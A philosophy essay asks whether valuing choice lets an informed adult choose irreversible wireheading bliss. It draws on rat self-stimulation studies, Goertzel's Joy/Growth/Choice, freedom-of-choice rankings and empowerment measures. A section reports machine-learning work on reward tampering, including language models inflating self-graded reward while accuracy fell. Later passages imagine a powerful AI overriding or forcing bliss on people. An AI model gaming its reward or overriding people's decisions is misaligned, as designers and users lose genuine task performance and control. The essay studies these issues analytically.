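# Freely chosen wireheading: can a value of choice allow people to give up choosing?

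## The question and its background

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on a brain or mind, without the activities that normally bring it. It raises a particular difficulty for moral views on which people should decide their own lives, because a person could choose a pleasure so complete that she never decides anything again. Suppose Ada is 40, healthy and informed, and expects to live 40 more years. An irreversible procedure would put her into permanent bliss, a state of constant intense pleasure that the person in it will never decide to leave. Ada has thought about the procedure for a long time, and she asks for it.

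Suppose also that the equipment will feed her and look after her body for the whole 40 years, that nobody depends on her, and that her care takes nothing from other people that they would miss. In real life these would be serious worries and might well settle the matter, but setting them aside leaves the question of what her choosing is worth. Call a principle a *choice value* if it counts people's choosing for themselves as good, or as binding on others, apart from its results. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, has no special difficulty with Ada's request, because forty years of intense pleasure is about as good a prospect as anyone could have. The case is difficult for people who hold a choice value, because Ada's request is a choice, and so is every decision she would otherwise have gone on to make.

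### The rat experiments

The idea that a wire could deliver pleasure goes back to an accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. James Olds, a psychologist fairly new to brain surgery, had aimed an electrode at the part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, and missed. Thompson's (1999) memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Olds gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into one corner of a large box, and the rat kept coming back to that corner. By the second day he could lead it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. He then left the rat unfed for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. It would get the current halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, where it stopped and never went on to the food.

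Olds and Milner reported the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Peter Milner was the graduate student who had taught Olds how to implant electrodes. To measure the strength of the effect, Olds let the animals turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever. The first rat pressed it about once every five seconds. When Olds switched the current off, the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

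*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes stronger effects in later rats. Once a rat had explored the box, it stepped on the pedal about five times an hour or less if it got nothing for doing so. With the electrode in the most effective places, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they endured far more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat. One rat pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

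The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. In a 1969 novella by Larry Niven, later titled *Death by Ecstasy*, the detective Gil Hamilton finds an old friend dead in a locked apartment, apparently starved, with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain. Hamilton refuses to believe his friend did this to himself and suspects foul play. Niven's stories explain the habit by referring to rat experiments in which, as he tells it, the rats press a lever until they die.

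Olds reported less uniform results. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, did keep pressing the pedal until they were exhausted. Rats with electrodes farther forward slowed down. One of them pressed 1,000 times whether it had the pedal for an hour a day or for 24 hours, which suggests that it had had enough. So the experiments do not establish that direct stimulation is irresistible in every part of the brain.

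These experiments do not quite establish that the stimulation is pleasant, either. Olds took the pressing as a sign of pleasure, and for decades most of his field agreed. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he and his colleagues believed until the late 1980s that wanting a reward and liking it were the same thing, and that they gave up this view because of their own studies of food reward in rats. Researchers can test for liking separately by putting sugar solution into a rat's mouth and watching for the rhythmic tongue movements that sweetness causes. According to a review, *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024), stimulating the hypothalamus makes an animal pursue the current, but this may be wanting with little enjoyment.

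The distinction matters for Ada because she is asking for pleasure. A device that gave her forty years of craving instead would not give her what she asked for, even if she seemed eager to go along with it, and someone observing only her behaviour might not notice. The case therefore has to assume that the procedure produces real and lasting enjoyment, which the rat experiments never showed. The rats also had to press the pedal again for every half-second of current, while Ada, in permanent bliss, would not have to do even that.

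### The same word in machine learning

Computer scientists also use "wireheading" to describe an AI system tampering with its own reward signal, and the two uses are easily confused. A reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a numerical signal that its designers intend as a measure of success at a task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a system with enough freedom of action could tamper with whatever computes this signal and give itself a high score. For example, a program that plays a board game might interfere with the sensor that counts the points. Amodei and colleagues also expected that a system would not be inclined to stop once it had found such a trick.

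Researchers use the word "wireheading" in slightly different ways. Everitt and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, connect it with changes to the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to Olds and Milner and apply it to any manipulation of the measurement in place of doing the task. They argue that the policy that earns the most reward tampers at every step if tampering always yields the maximum reward of 1 per step, honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1, and the chance to tamper never goes away. Under these conditions, a step of honest work earns at least 1 − *r* less than tampering and brings no extra reward later.

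Africa and Ting tested this on two small language models, which they trained on three tasks with the model's own grade of its answer as the reward. The effect was largest in summarization, where the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. When trained with outside grading, the same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20. An agent can fall into wireheading even when completing its task would bring more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave a simple learning agent a set of artificial needs, rewarded it for relieving them, and added an action that reset the needs at once. The agent's task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on every layout that Metoyer checked, some route to the goal gave more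 total reward than any failure could.

In these cases, someone else set the task and used the reward as a proxy for it. Wireheading is a fault by the designer's standard, whether or not the system feels anything. Ada has no such designer. People may have evolved to take pleasure in food, company and achievement because this led them to pursue those things, but it is hard to see why that would oblige her to keep her pleasure tied to them. If there is something wrong with what she asks for, it must be for another reason.

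A third use of "wireheading" falls between the other two. A system rewarded by people's approval can get more reward by changing the people. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) calls this "wireheading" and notes that the change in preferences then happens inside the user. Ada's case, as described, is different because nobody has tried to change her wishes. This use would fit if whoever offered her the bliss had first made her want it.

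Philosophers more often approach these questions through the experience machine, an imaginary device Robert Nozick described in 1974 that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. He used it to argue that pleasure is not all that matters to people. His machine supplies what feels like a full life, with friends, projects and presumably decisions, whereas Ada would have only the pleasure.

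### Joy, growth and choice

Most discussions of the experience machine are about whether the person inside is well off. Ben Goertzel, an artificial intelligence researcher, approached it differently. His writings are useful for Ada's case because he treats both pleasure and choice as basic values and anticipates a world where people could have what she wants.

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, looked for values that could guide a future in which technology changes the nature of mind itself. Humans already disagree about what is good in human life, and he saw no chance that rules made for human societies would carry over to minds far beyond the human. A value system that could do so would have to be "very abstract indeed", he wrote, but it would be useless if it were so abstract that it had no content. He started with happiness but found it insufficient by itself,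 because a universe that maximized happiness might be a single wave of ecstasy with no minds or lives left in it, which he called the "universal orgasm". So he added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But happiness and growth together would still allow a powerful mind to painlessly dissolve unhappy or unproductive people and replace them with better ones. He therefore added choice as a third value, meaning that sentient beings should be free to choose their own destiny, even if they want unhappiness or stagnation.

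Five years later the three had become Joy, Growth and Choice, and Goertzel (2009), in *Joy, Growth and Choice*, tried to define them.

- Joy is the feeling of increasing unity, togetherness and order.
- Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones. It needs some continuity, so that the old patterns expand and improve and do not merely give way to a stream of novelties.
- Choice gets no one-line definition. Goertzel called it the most complicated of the three, and the only one that requires individual minds. A cosmos could contain joy and growth without any individuals in it. "Valuing choice means valuing individuals that decide."

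None of this depends on a strong view of free will. Goertzel allowed that these individuals might understand their own choices as the product of their internal dynamics and the processes around them. For him, it is enough that they still have intentions of their own.

Goertzel (2011) returned to the definitions again in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)*. He described growth as the change from present possibility into future actuality, as when a seed becomes a plant. He described choice as the change from future possibility into present actuality, in which only some of the many things that might happen do. He now declined to define joy ("Joy just is").

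The 2011 version is neater, but it seems too broad. Goertzel's own example of choice in it is a plant, which could have grown in many ways but grows in one, and human free will becomes a special case of this. On that reading, choice would continue in Ada's room after the procedure, since her heart would beat at one of many possible rates and the pump would deliver one of many possible amounts of food. The 2009 version avoids this consequence because it ties choice to an individual who decides, and after the procedure Ada no longer does. The earlier wording is therefore better for anyone who wants a choice value to bear on her request.

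Goertzel considered more than one scheme for weighing the three values against one another, but the difficulty is clear from their definitions alone. He wanted people to be free to choose stagnation, and he also wanted a universe of individuals that decide. Ada is asking for a form of stagnation in which she would no longer be one of those individuals.

### Three replies to Ada

The simplest reply is to let her go ahead. The life is hers, she knows what she is asking for, and a principle that people should decide their own lives looks empty if it doesn't cover strange decisions. But she would then stop choosing at 40, when she would otherwise have made decisions for another four decades, perhaps including a decision to ask again at 50 or to drop the idea. If choosing is good, letting her go ahead gives up nearly all her remaining choices for the sake of one.

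One could instead forbid it to protect those decades. Ada would keep her ability to choose and almost all of the choices that come with it. But someone would have overruled a healthy, informed adult on a matter that mainly concerns herself, on the grounds that letting her decide is important. If she kept wanting bliss, someone would also have to keep refusing her, possibly for the rest of her life, and she would spend the years this saved in a condition she had tried to leave.

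Both difficulties disappear if Ada's choice is not a real choice. Stopping her would then override nothing, and a choice value could count all forty years in favor of refusal. This reply might be right, but it needs an argument, and there are several different candidates. Perhaps nobody can understand permanent bliss well enough to agree to it beforehand. Perhaps the people who offer it have influenced her in ways she cannot see. Or perhaps a decision that destroys the capacity to decide does not deserve the protection that other decisions get. Niven's detective could look for a crime, but Ada is, by stipulation, informed and under no pressure from anyone.

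Any such argument must also avoid ruling out too many other choices. People have children, undergo sterilization and refuse life-saving treatment. They cannot undo these decisions and often do not know beforehand what the result will be like, but few would say that none of them has really chosen. Ada's wish for bliss also cannot itself be the evidence that she is incompetent. A rule that counts people as competent to decide about the offer only if they refuse it assumes its conclusion, and it would leave Ada no way to show that she meant what she asked.

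## What it can mean to value choice, and what each meaning says about giving it up

People can appeal to the value of choice to object both to letting Ada have the procedure, because she would lose her later choices, and to stopping her, because that would disregard the choice she has made. But people who value choice can mean at least four things by it. They may want others to leave people's decisions alone. They may want people to have as many options as possible over their lives, or as much power as possible to affect what happens. Or they may want people to keep the ability to decide, however they use it. People usually don't have to say which they mean, because drugging someone and locking her up is objectionable on all four readings. In Ada's case, the answer depends on which reading they choose.

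### Leaving decisions alone

On the first reading, valuing choice means that other people have a duty not to interfere with Ada's decisions about things that are hers to decide. Her request then raises no conflict. People who let her have the procedure respect her choice, and once she is in bliss, she makes no further choices for anyone to override.

A person can value choice by respecting it or by promoting it. Respecting choice means not interfering with the choices people make, even if they make far fewer choices overall as a result. Many duties work this way. For example, a person who takes promises seriously keeps the promises she makes, but she doesn't make extra promises just to have more to keep. Promoting choice means acting so that as much choice as possible exists over time.

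Respecting choice and promoting choice conflict whenever overriding one decision would save several others. Suppose a hospital director could get another hospital to release five patients it is holding against their will, but only by holding one of her own patients against his will. Promoting choice would mean holding him, which respecting choice forbids. In Ada's case, the one choice and the many all belong to her. Overriding her decision would not sacrifice her to anyone else, but it would still interfere with her choice, so respecting choice rules it out.

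People who respect choice and people who promote it also disagree about whether refusing to help Ada is equivalent to stopping her. Suppose the only clinic that can perform the procedure decides not to. A person who respects choice can leave the clinic free to refuse, because it has only failed to supply something Ada wanted and has not interfered with her. On this view, Ada may do as she likes but is not entitled to anyone's help. For a person who promotes choice, the refusal is equivalent to a legal ban if both leave Ada with the same options for forty years.

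### Counting options

The second reading treats choice as something there can be more or less of, so it needs a measure. Economists have approached this by ranking menus, the sets of options open to a person at one moment. The simplest ranking counts the options. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) that three fairly modest axioms imply this ranking. A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ~ B means that they tie, and A ≻ B means that A offers more.

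- All menus with a single option tie, so {x} ~ {y}. None of them gives the person any choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than one, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change their order. If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

If the ranking is also transitive, A ≽ B holds exactly when A has at least as many options as B. Adding z to both sides of {x} ~ {y} gives {x, z} ~ {y, z}. So swapping one option for another doesn't change a menu's rank, and repeated swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size. Similarly, if we add the same options to both sides of {x, y} ≻ {x}, the menu with the extra option stays ahead however many we add, so a larger menu always ranks above a smaller one.

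The ranking does not depend on what the options are. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, retells an example by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden about a prisoner whose guards lock him in his cell every night. One night he learns that the guards will no longer lock the cells but will shoot any prisoner who walks out. By Pattanaik and Xu's ranking he is now freer, because he has two options instead of one.

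Counting options also requires a way to deal with time. The obvious way is to add up the options a person has over her life. Suppose Ada has 10 options a year for 40 years. If bliss is also available in the first year, she has 11 options that year. If she accepts it, she has 1 option in each of the remaining 39 years.

| | Total number of options | Total of log₂(menu size) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may offer her bliss | 40 × 10 = 400 | 132.9 |
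| She gets the offer and declines | 11 + 39 × 10 = 401 | 133.0 |
| She gets the offer and accepts | 11 + 39 × 1 = 50 | 3.5 |

If *p* is the chance that she accepts, allowing the offer gives her 401 − 351*p* options on average, which is more than 400 only if *p* is below 1/351, or about 0.28%. A maximizer who thinks an eleventh option adds less freedom than a second one could instead add up the logarithms of the menu sizes, as in the right-hand column. Allowing the offer then adds log₂(11/10) once but could remove log₂ 10 in each of 39 years, so the limit on *p* falls to about 0.11%.

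A maximizer of options can therefore offer bliss only where almost nobody would accept it. Among 3,510 people like Ada, it can make the offer if nine would accept, but if eleven would, it must withhold the offer from all 3,510. Ada has already asked for the procedure, so her *p* is close to 1 and the maximizer must refuse her, because on this view the added option is worth having only if she turns it down.

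Changing the numbers does not help much. If bliss is important enough to count as *w* ordinary options, the limit becomes *w*/351, so bliss would have to count as about 176 options before the maximizer could offer it to people with an even chance of accepting. Discounting later years would allow this only if next year's options counted for less than a fifth of this year's. The limit does rise as Ada gets older, because she has less to lose. If the one-year offer came when she was 78, with a single year left after it, the limit would be 1 in 9.

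The same arithmetic also counts against much more ordinary decisions. Suppose a strict religious order would leave Ada 5 options a year for the rest of her life. A maximizer could leave her free to join only if the chance that she would join was below 1 in 195, or about 0.5%. Marriages, long apprenticeships and having children also take away options for years, and many people would say that their freedom is partly for making such commitments. If adding up options gives the wrong answer about the religious order, it is also weak evidence about bliss.

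On this reading Ada's choice mostly defeats the value. Having the offer gives her one extra option, and taking it costs her 351.

### Wanting room to change one's mind

People usually want options because they might use them. David Kreps built a theory on this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). Someone booking a restaurant for next week may expect to want fish and still prefer a place that also serves steak, in case she feels differently when she gets there. Kreps assumed that preferences over menus are complete and transitive, and that adding options never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings no gain either.

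He proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if she had a list of tastes *s* that she might turn out to have, and valued each menu A by

V(A) = Σₛ max over *x* in A of *u*(*x*, *s*).

For each taste she might have, she finds the option she would like best, and she adds up the results. An option adds value only if she would pick it under at least one of those tastes.

Suppose Ada thinks there is a nine in ten chance that she will go on wanting bliss, in which case bliss is worth 10 to her and ordinary life 4. Otherwise, she will find something she cares about more, and ordinary life will be worth 30 while bliss is still worth 10. Committing to bliss is worth 10, while keeping both options open is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. This gives her some reason to wait, although she goes without bliss in the meantime. But if none of the tastes she might have would make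 her prefer ordinary life, keeping it open would be worth nothing, and she could give up all her later options without losing any flexibility she valued.

This seems a more sensible way to treat menus than counting options, and it explains why the prisoner gains nothing from the unlocked door. But it is not quite a value of choice, because it values options only as a means to better results. It also takes Ada's possible tastes as given, whereas the procedure would settle her tastes permanently. Kreps's formula does not determine whether the tastes she would have had without the procedure are the ones that matter.

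### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice could not have value for its own sake, beyond its value as insurance. He sets out five conditions that he thinks any such value would have to meet.

- If a rational person could prefer *x* to *y*, and a rational person could also prefer *y* to *x*, then {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}.
- Suppose a menu contains an option that every rational person prefers to some newcomers. Adding the newcomers does not make the freedom of choice better.
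- Adding options to a menu never makes the freedom of choice worse.
- No menu with only one option offers better freedom of choice than another menu with only one option.
- The relation "at least as good freedom of choice as" is transitive.

All five sound reasonable, but they lead to a contradiction in an ordinary case. Someone might buy insurance, skip it, or get it free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy it or skip it, because buying is safer and skipping is cheaper, but they would all rather get it free.

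Adding buying and skipping to the menu {free} does not make the freedom of choice better, by the second condition, or worse, by the third, so {free} ties with {buy, skip, free}. By the third condition, {buy, skip, free} is also at least as good as {buy, skip}, which is better than {buy} by the first condition. By transitivity, {free} is better than {buy}. But each of these menus has only one option, so by the fourth condition neither can be better than the other.

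Any one of the conditions could be false. Gustafsson rejects the first because it is the only one that implies that some menus differ in this kind of value. Without it, all menus can be equal in this value, and none offers any intrinsically valuable freedom of choice. Choice could still help people get what they want.

The menu rankings above are a good test of his argument, because each avoids the contradiction by breaking a condition. Counting options breaks the second condition, since three options always beat one. Thomas Hurka defends this result. He thinks agency is an ideal, and that a person with ten options realizes it more fully than a person with only the best of them, because she is responsible for rejecting the other nine. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee who may keep her salary or lower it to any smaller amount. Hurka's view implies that her employer has given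 her something of value by offering this choice, which is hard to believe.

Gustafsson also gives a more general argument against Hurka. In it, a person has a free insurance policy and is then offered two others that differ from it only in ways no rational person cares about. The additions do not seem to improve her freedom of choice. The two additions are then made worse, until one is buying insurance and the other is skipping it. Making options worse does not seem to improve her freedom of choice either, so adding these worse options to the free policy does not improve it. Someone who counts options would have to reject the first step and hold that three nearly identical policies are better than one. That position is consistent, but it makes the number of options look less like a measure of anything worth having.

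Kreps's formula breaks the fourth condition instead, ranking {free} above {buy} because free insurance is better to get. Amartya Sen has objected to the same condition for a reason closer to freedom. Suppose you would have chosen to spend Sunday reading *Cymbeline*. Being ordered to read *Cymbeline* and being ordered to read a film star's memoirs both leave you without a choice, but Sen thinks it absurd to call you equally unfree in both cases. Gustafsson answers that Sen is talking about the freedom to lead the life one would choose, which differs from freedom of choice. That seems right about the paradox, but the distinction is also a reason to doubt the table above, which gives Ada 1 option a year in bliss whether she asked for it or someone forced her into it. In Sen's wider sense, these lives would not be equally unfree.

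A third way out is to count only the options that a rational person might pick. Both options in {buy, skip} qualify, but adding free insurance leaves only one that does, so this way of counting breaks the third condition. Gustafsson objects that the free policy might be only very slightly better than the alternatives. The large loss of freedom would then outweigh the tiny gain from the policy, so getting another good option would leave the person worse off overall, which he thinks no liberal should accept.

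Jones and Sugden, who proved a similar result in 1982, suggest that two ideas are involved: a menu should suit many reasonable preferences, and choosing from it should be a significant act. Free insurance helps with the first but undermines the second, because it makes a hard decision trivial. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we ask about the overall value of freedom of choice, with both ideas taken together. But this reply overlooks that if adding an option can raise one part of a value and lower another, the total may fall, so there is less reason to believe the third condition. Anyone who avoids the contradiction this way must accept that adding a good option sometimes makes a person's freedom of choice worse. That is odd, but arguably less odd than holding that no choice is ever worth having for itself.

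If every rational person would prefer bliss, as some hedonists might say, then Ada's offer is like the free policy in the insurance example. By Gustafsson's second and third conditions, the ten other things she could do add nothing to her freedom of choice once bliss is on the menu. If every rational person would prefer something else, the offer adds nothing to her freedom of choice, and the one extra option in the first year should not have counted. The offer improves her freedom of choice only if rational people can disagree about bliss. So we have to decide what it would be rational to think of the offer before we can work out how much choice it gives her.

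The paradox is also limited in scope. Gustafsson leaves out any freedom that an option would bring about later, so his conditions compare single menus and give no way to add up forty years of them. He argues against a kind of value that ranks menus. A duty not to interfere with people's decisions does not rank them, so someone who holds the first reading can accept everything he says.

### Power to affect what happens

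On the third reading, what matters is how much difference a person's actions can make. Having many options is not enough, because they could all lead to the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of this in *Empowerment*, although they were not writing about ethics. They wanted a general aim for animals and artificial agents that did not need redesigning for every task. One of their examples was the board game Othello, where players do better on average if they seek positions that give them more moves.

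Their measure comes from the theory of communication. Think of an agent's action A as a message and of what its sensors pick up later, S, as the message received. The mutual information between the two is the average number of bits that S carries about A:

I(A; S) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)],

where the sum runs over all actions *a* and all sensor states *s*. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways the agent might distribute its actions, so it is the maximum of I(A; S) over *p*(*a*). The action can also be a sequence of several actions.

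A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit of empowerment. If a tenth of the time the light does the opposite of what she wants, she has about 0.53 bits, and if the switch has no effect, she has none. Only effects that she can perceive count. Klyubin and his co-authors mention a person who can make a particular neuron in her brain fire. A neurosurgeon could see this, but if the person herself never notices any result, it adds nothing to her empowerment.

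If each of Ada's 10 yearly options leads reliably to a different outcome that she can perceive, her empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In permanent bliss nothing she does makes a difference, so it is 0. Whether empowerment counts against accepting the offer depends on when we measure it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that where nothing happens by chance, empowerment over a stretch of time is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses that events could take. Looking ahead from 40, Ada has 10⁴⁰ possible courses without the offer and 10⁴⁰ + 1 with it. If we measure once, at the start, the offer raises her empowerment by a minute amount, even if she is certain to accept. If we measure again every year and add up the results, accepting removes nearly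 all of the total.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the effects matter to anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two assistants. One gives a person a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with anything she could want. On each of three turns, she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The other assistant lets her reach one of four goals she might have, on any of the three turns, or reach none, which makes 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will give her the switches.

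Suppose the procedure left Ada able to move her hands, and someone put the switches beside her bed. She would never touch them. But empowerment depends on what her actions could do, not on which actions she will take, so she would score 9 bits over three turns, close to what three years of her ordinary life would give her. Someone who values choice would not think the switches had made up for the procedure.

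### Systems that aim to empower people

Some researchers want AI systems to pursue a better version of this aim. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective that leads a system to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing what those goals are. They tested it in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's path. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

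Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised measure from a set of axioms. For every possible goal *g*, the system estimates C(*g*), the chance that the person would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1 and the suggested value is 2. If she can reach any of *k* goals for certain, she has log₂ *k* bits. The exponent favors reliability. Four goals that she could each reach with a chance of one half add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so they give her no more power than a single certain one.

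Heitzig and Potham's model allows for people's mistakes, so more options do not always mean more power. They also show that a system may ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. In their example, a person makes a mistake a tenth of the time and each step of delay brings a 1% loss. The best policy is to obey after one order and one confirmation, because a person whose orders were never carried out could not reach the goals they gave orders for. This result would favor Ada, but the robot in the example gives no weight to the person's power at later times.

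A system that does care about later power would treat her differently. Heitzig and Potham expect, though they do not prove it, that such a system would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed that they would most probably not use them. This is very close to the result for the maximizer of options, and their formula can be even stricter. If Ada is the only person, the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty are 1, and each later year is discounted by 1%, then a year in which she can reach *k* goals for certain counts as a loss of 1/*k*. The system tries to keep the expected total loss small. Having an eleventh option reduces the loss once, by 1/10 − 1/11, or about 0.009. Accepting bliss adds 0.9 to the loss in each of 39 years, or about 28.9 in total after discounting. So making the offer lowers the expected total only if her chance of accepting is below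 about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200. The maximization is soft, meaning that the system takes better actions more often but not always, so it would become more likely to refuse her as that chance rose.

The strictness is partly deliberate. Under the settings in the 2025 version, a system that took away somebody's last choice between two things could not make up for it by giving more power to one other person who already had at least that much. This is a sensible safeguard against a system or powerful group that tries to take control away from people. But the formula only records how much power Ada has each year, so it gives the same total whether someone took her power away or she gave it up. For a person who respects choice, that difference would decide whether the loss was acceptable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective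 for an AI system by itself.

### Keeping the ability to decide

On the fourth reading, valuing choice means protecting Ada's capacity to decide, which is distinct from both her options and her power. A prisoner in a locked cell has few options and little power, but she can still weigh reasons and make up her mind. Someone under anaesthetic in a palace has many options but cannot decide to take any of them.

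*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* comes close to this reading. Its authors describe agency as a capacity to act effectively in the world, which requires people to be able to predict the results of their actions and to bring about changes. They want AI systems to treat preserving this capacity as a primary goal, separate from doing what people intend, and they think AI systems will increasingly have to judge what preserves it. They hold that a person's agency should not depend even on her long-term intentions, so Ada's settled wish for bliss would not be enough to justify giving her the procedure. But their main reason is that AI systems can change what people intend, which gives much less support for setting aside a wish that is really Ada's own.

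Ada's choice both fulfils this value and defeats it, because she would be using her capacity to decide to end that capacity. Whether that is acceptable depends on what kind of protection the capacity should have. The law stops other people from taking a person's kidney but lets her give one away. In some countries, the law forbids even the owner of a historic building to demolish it. Ada may give up her capacity to decide if it should be protected like a kidney, but not if it should be protected like a historic building.

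One reason for the stricter view is that all Ada's other choices depend on this capacity, which sets its loss apart from others. But then it is hard to see why the amount of time she has left should matter, and most people think it does. Some dying patients agree to sedation that will keep them unconscious until they die. They too give up deciding for good, and few people think their doctors do wrong to let them. Part of the explanation is that these patients escape suffering, while Ada is not suffering. Another part is surely that they have only days left. Someone who would allow the sedation because the patients have only days left, and who objects to Ada's procedure because she has forty years left, is mainly concerned with how much choosing she would miss. This concern belongs to the second reading and has the same difficulties about counting.

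Suppose a different procedure left Ada's reasoning undamaged but made her so content that she never again wanted to decide anything. She would keep her capacity to decide for forty years without using it. Anyone who objects to this procedure as much as to the original one must want Ada to go on making decisions, not merely to be able to make them. Goertzel's phrase "individuals that decide" also seems to require actual decisions.

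## How Joy, Growth and Choice treats a free choice of bliss

Goertzel wanted joy and growth as well as choice, so his system needs a way to decide between them when they conflict. In his 2004 essay, he added the three values one at a time, and Ada's request gets a different answer at each stage.

In the simplest version, which Goertzel calls Cosmic Hedonism, the only goal is to have as much happiness in the cosmos as possible. A very powerful AI with this goal, the kind of system Goertzel had in mind, would give the procedure to Ada and also to her neighbor Tom, who hates the idea, as long as bliss would make him happier than his present life does. Ada's request would matter only as evidence of what makes her happy.

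Goertzel adds growth to joy to exclude the "universal orgasm", and calls the result Joyous Growth. It also counts against Ada's procedure, unless her bliss came with a little novelty. Since it usually isn't possible to maximize both joy and growth at once, Goertzel proposes maximizing a weighted average of them, and he leaves the weights open. But anyone's growth counts, so an AI could put both Ada and Tom into bliss and make up the lost growth somewhere else. Goertzel saw that this version was bad for humans, who are far from maximally happy, and he thought the human race would probably not continue in a universe run this way.

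So Goertzel added choice and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. People may now choose unhappiness or stagnation. If Ada may turn down both joy and growth, she can presumably turn down growth alone. However, he also writes that free choice for everyone is "not an absolute commandment". It is one of three quantities, and the other two can outweigh it.

Goertzel's reason is that people's wills conflict, so not everyone can have what they choose. When two wills conflict, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. This is a good reason to overrule some choices, but it doesn't apply to Ada's, which conflicts with nobody else's. Goertzel might have meant that choices are binding unless they conflict, but he discusses that rule separately, as a variant of his own. In the main version, then, joy and growth must be able to outweigh even a choice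 that nobody opposes.

His wording is not entirely clear on this. He writes that even if an AI found a better use for the matter humans are made of, their choices "will still be respected and figured into the equation". Respecting Ada's choice would make her decision final, whereas other considerations could outweigh it if the AI only figured it into an equation.

### A worked example

How easily she would lose depends on numbers that Goertzel doesn't give. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each kind of life gets a score from 0 to 1 on each value, covering the rest of the person's life.

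| | Joy | Growth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary life | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Overriding a person's decision removes a further *k* units of choice, whatever the person decided. The weights of joy, growth and choice are *w*ⱼ, *w*g and *w*c, which add up to 1. Bliss scores *w*ⱼ in total, and ordinary life scores 0.5*w*ⱼ + 0.6*w*g + 0.9*w*c.

Suppose ordinary life has the higher total. Stopping Ada would give her the score of an ordinary life minus *k* × *w*c, so the AI lets her go ahead only if this is less than the score for bliss. Now suppose bliss has the higher total. Putting Tom into bliss against his will gives the score for bliss minus *k* × *w*c, so the AI leaves him alone only if this is less than the score for ordinary life. Both conditions come to the same thing. The person's own decision settles the matter only if

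|score of ordinary life − score of bliss| < *k* × *w*c.

| Weights (joy, growth, choice) | Bliss | Ordinary life | *k* must be above | If *k* is lower, the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | stops Ada |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.91 | stops Ada |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | (cannot happen) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 2.5 | puts Tom into bliss |

With equal weights, the AI stops people who want bliss unless *k* is above 1. With most of the weight on joy, it leaves Ada alone but forces bliss on Tom unless *k* is above 2.5. A very small penalty for overriding is enough to let people decide for themselves only when the two lives score equally. If *k* is 0.5 and growth and choice have equal weights, people get to decide only if joy has between a half and two thirds of the total weight.

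Giving choice more weight hardly protects Ada. Raising its weight from a third to 0.8 lowers the limit on *k* only from 1 to 0.91, and if choice were the only value, the limit would still be 0.9. The extra weight makes it worse to override her, but it also makes it worse for her to lose a lifetime of choosing. A high *k* does protect her, since *k* expresses how bad it is to override a decision compared with having fewer decisions made. Someone who only promotes choice would set *k* close to 0, while someone who respects choice would not accept any finite *k*. Goertzel's definitions of choice don't determine what *k* should be.

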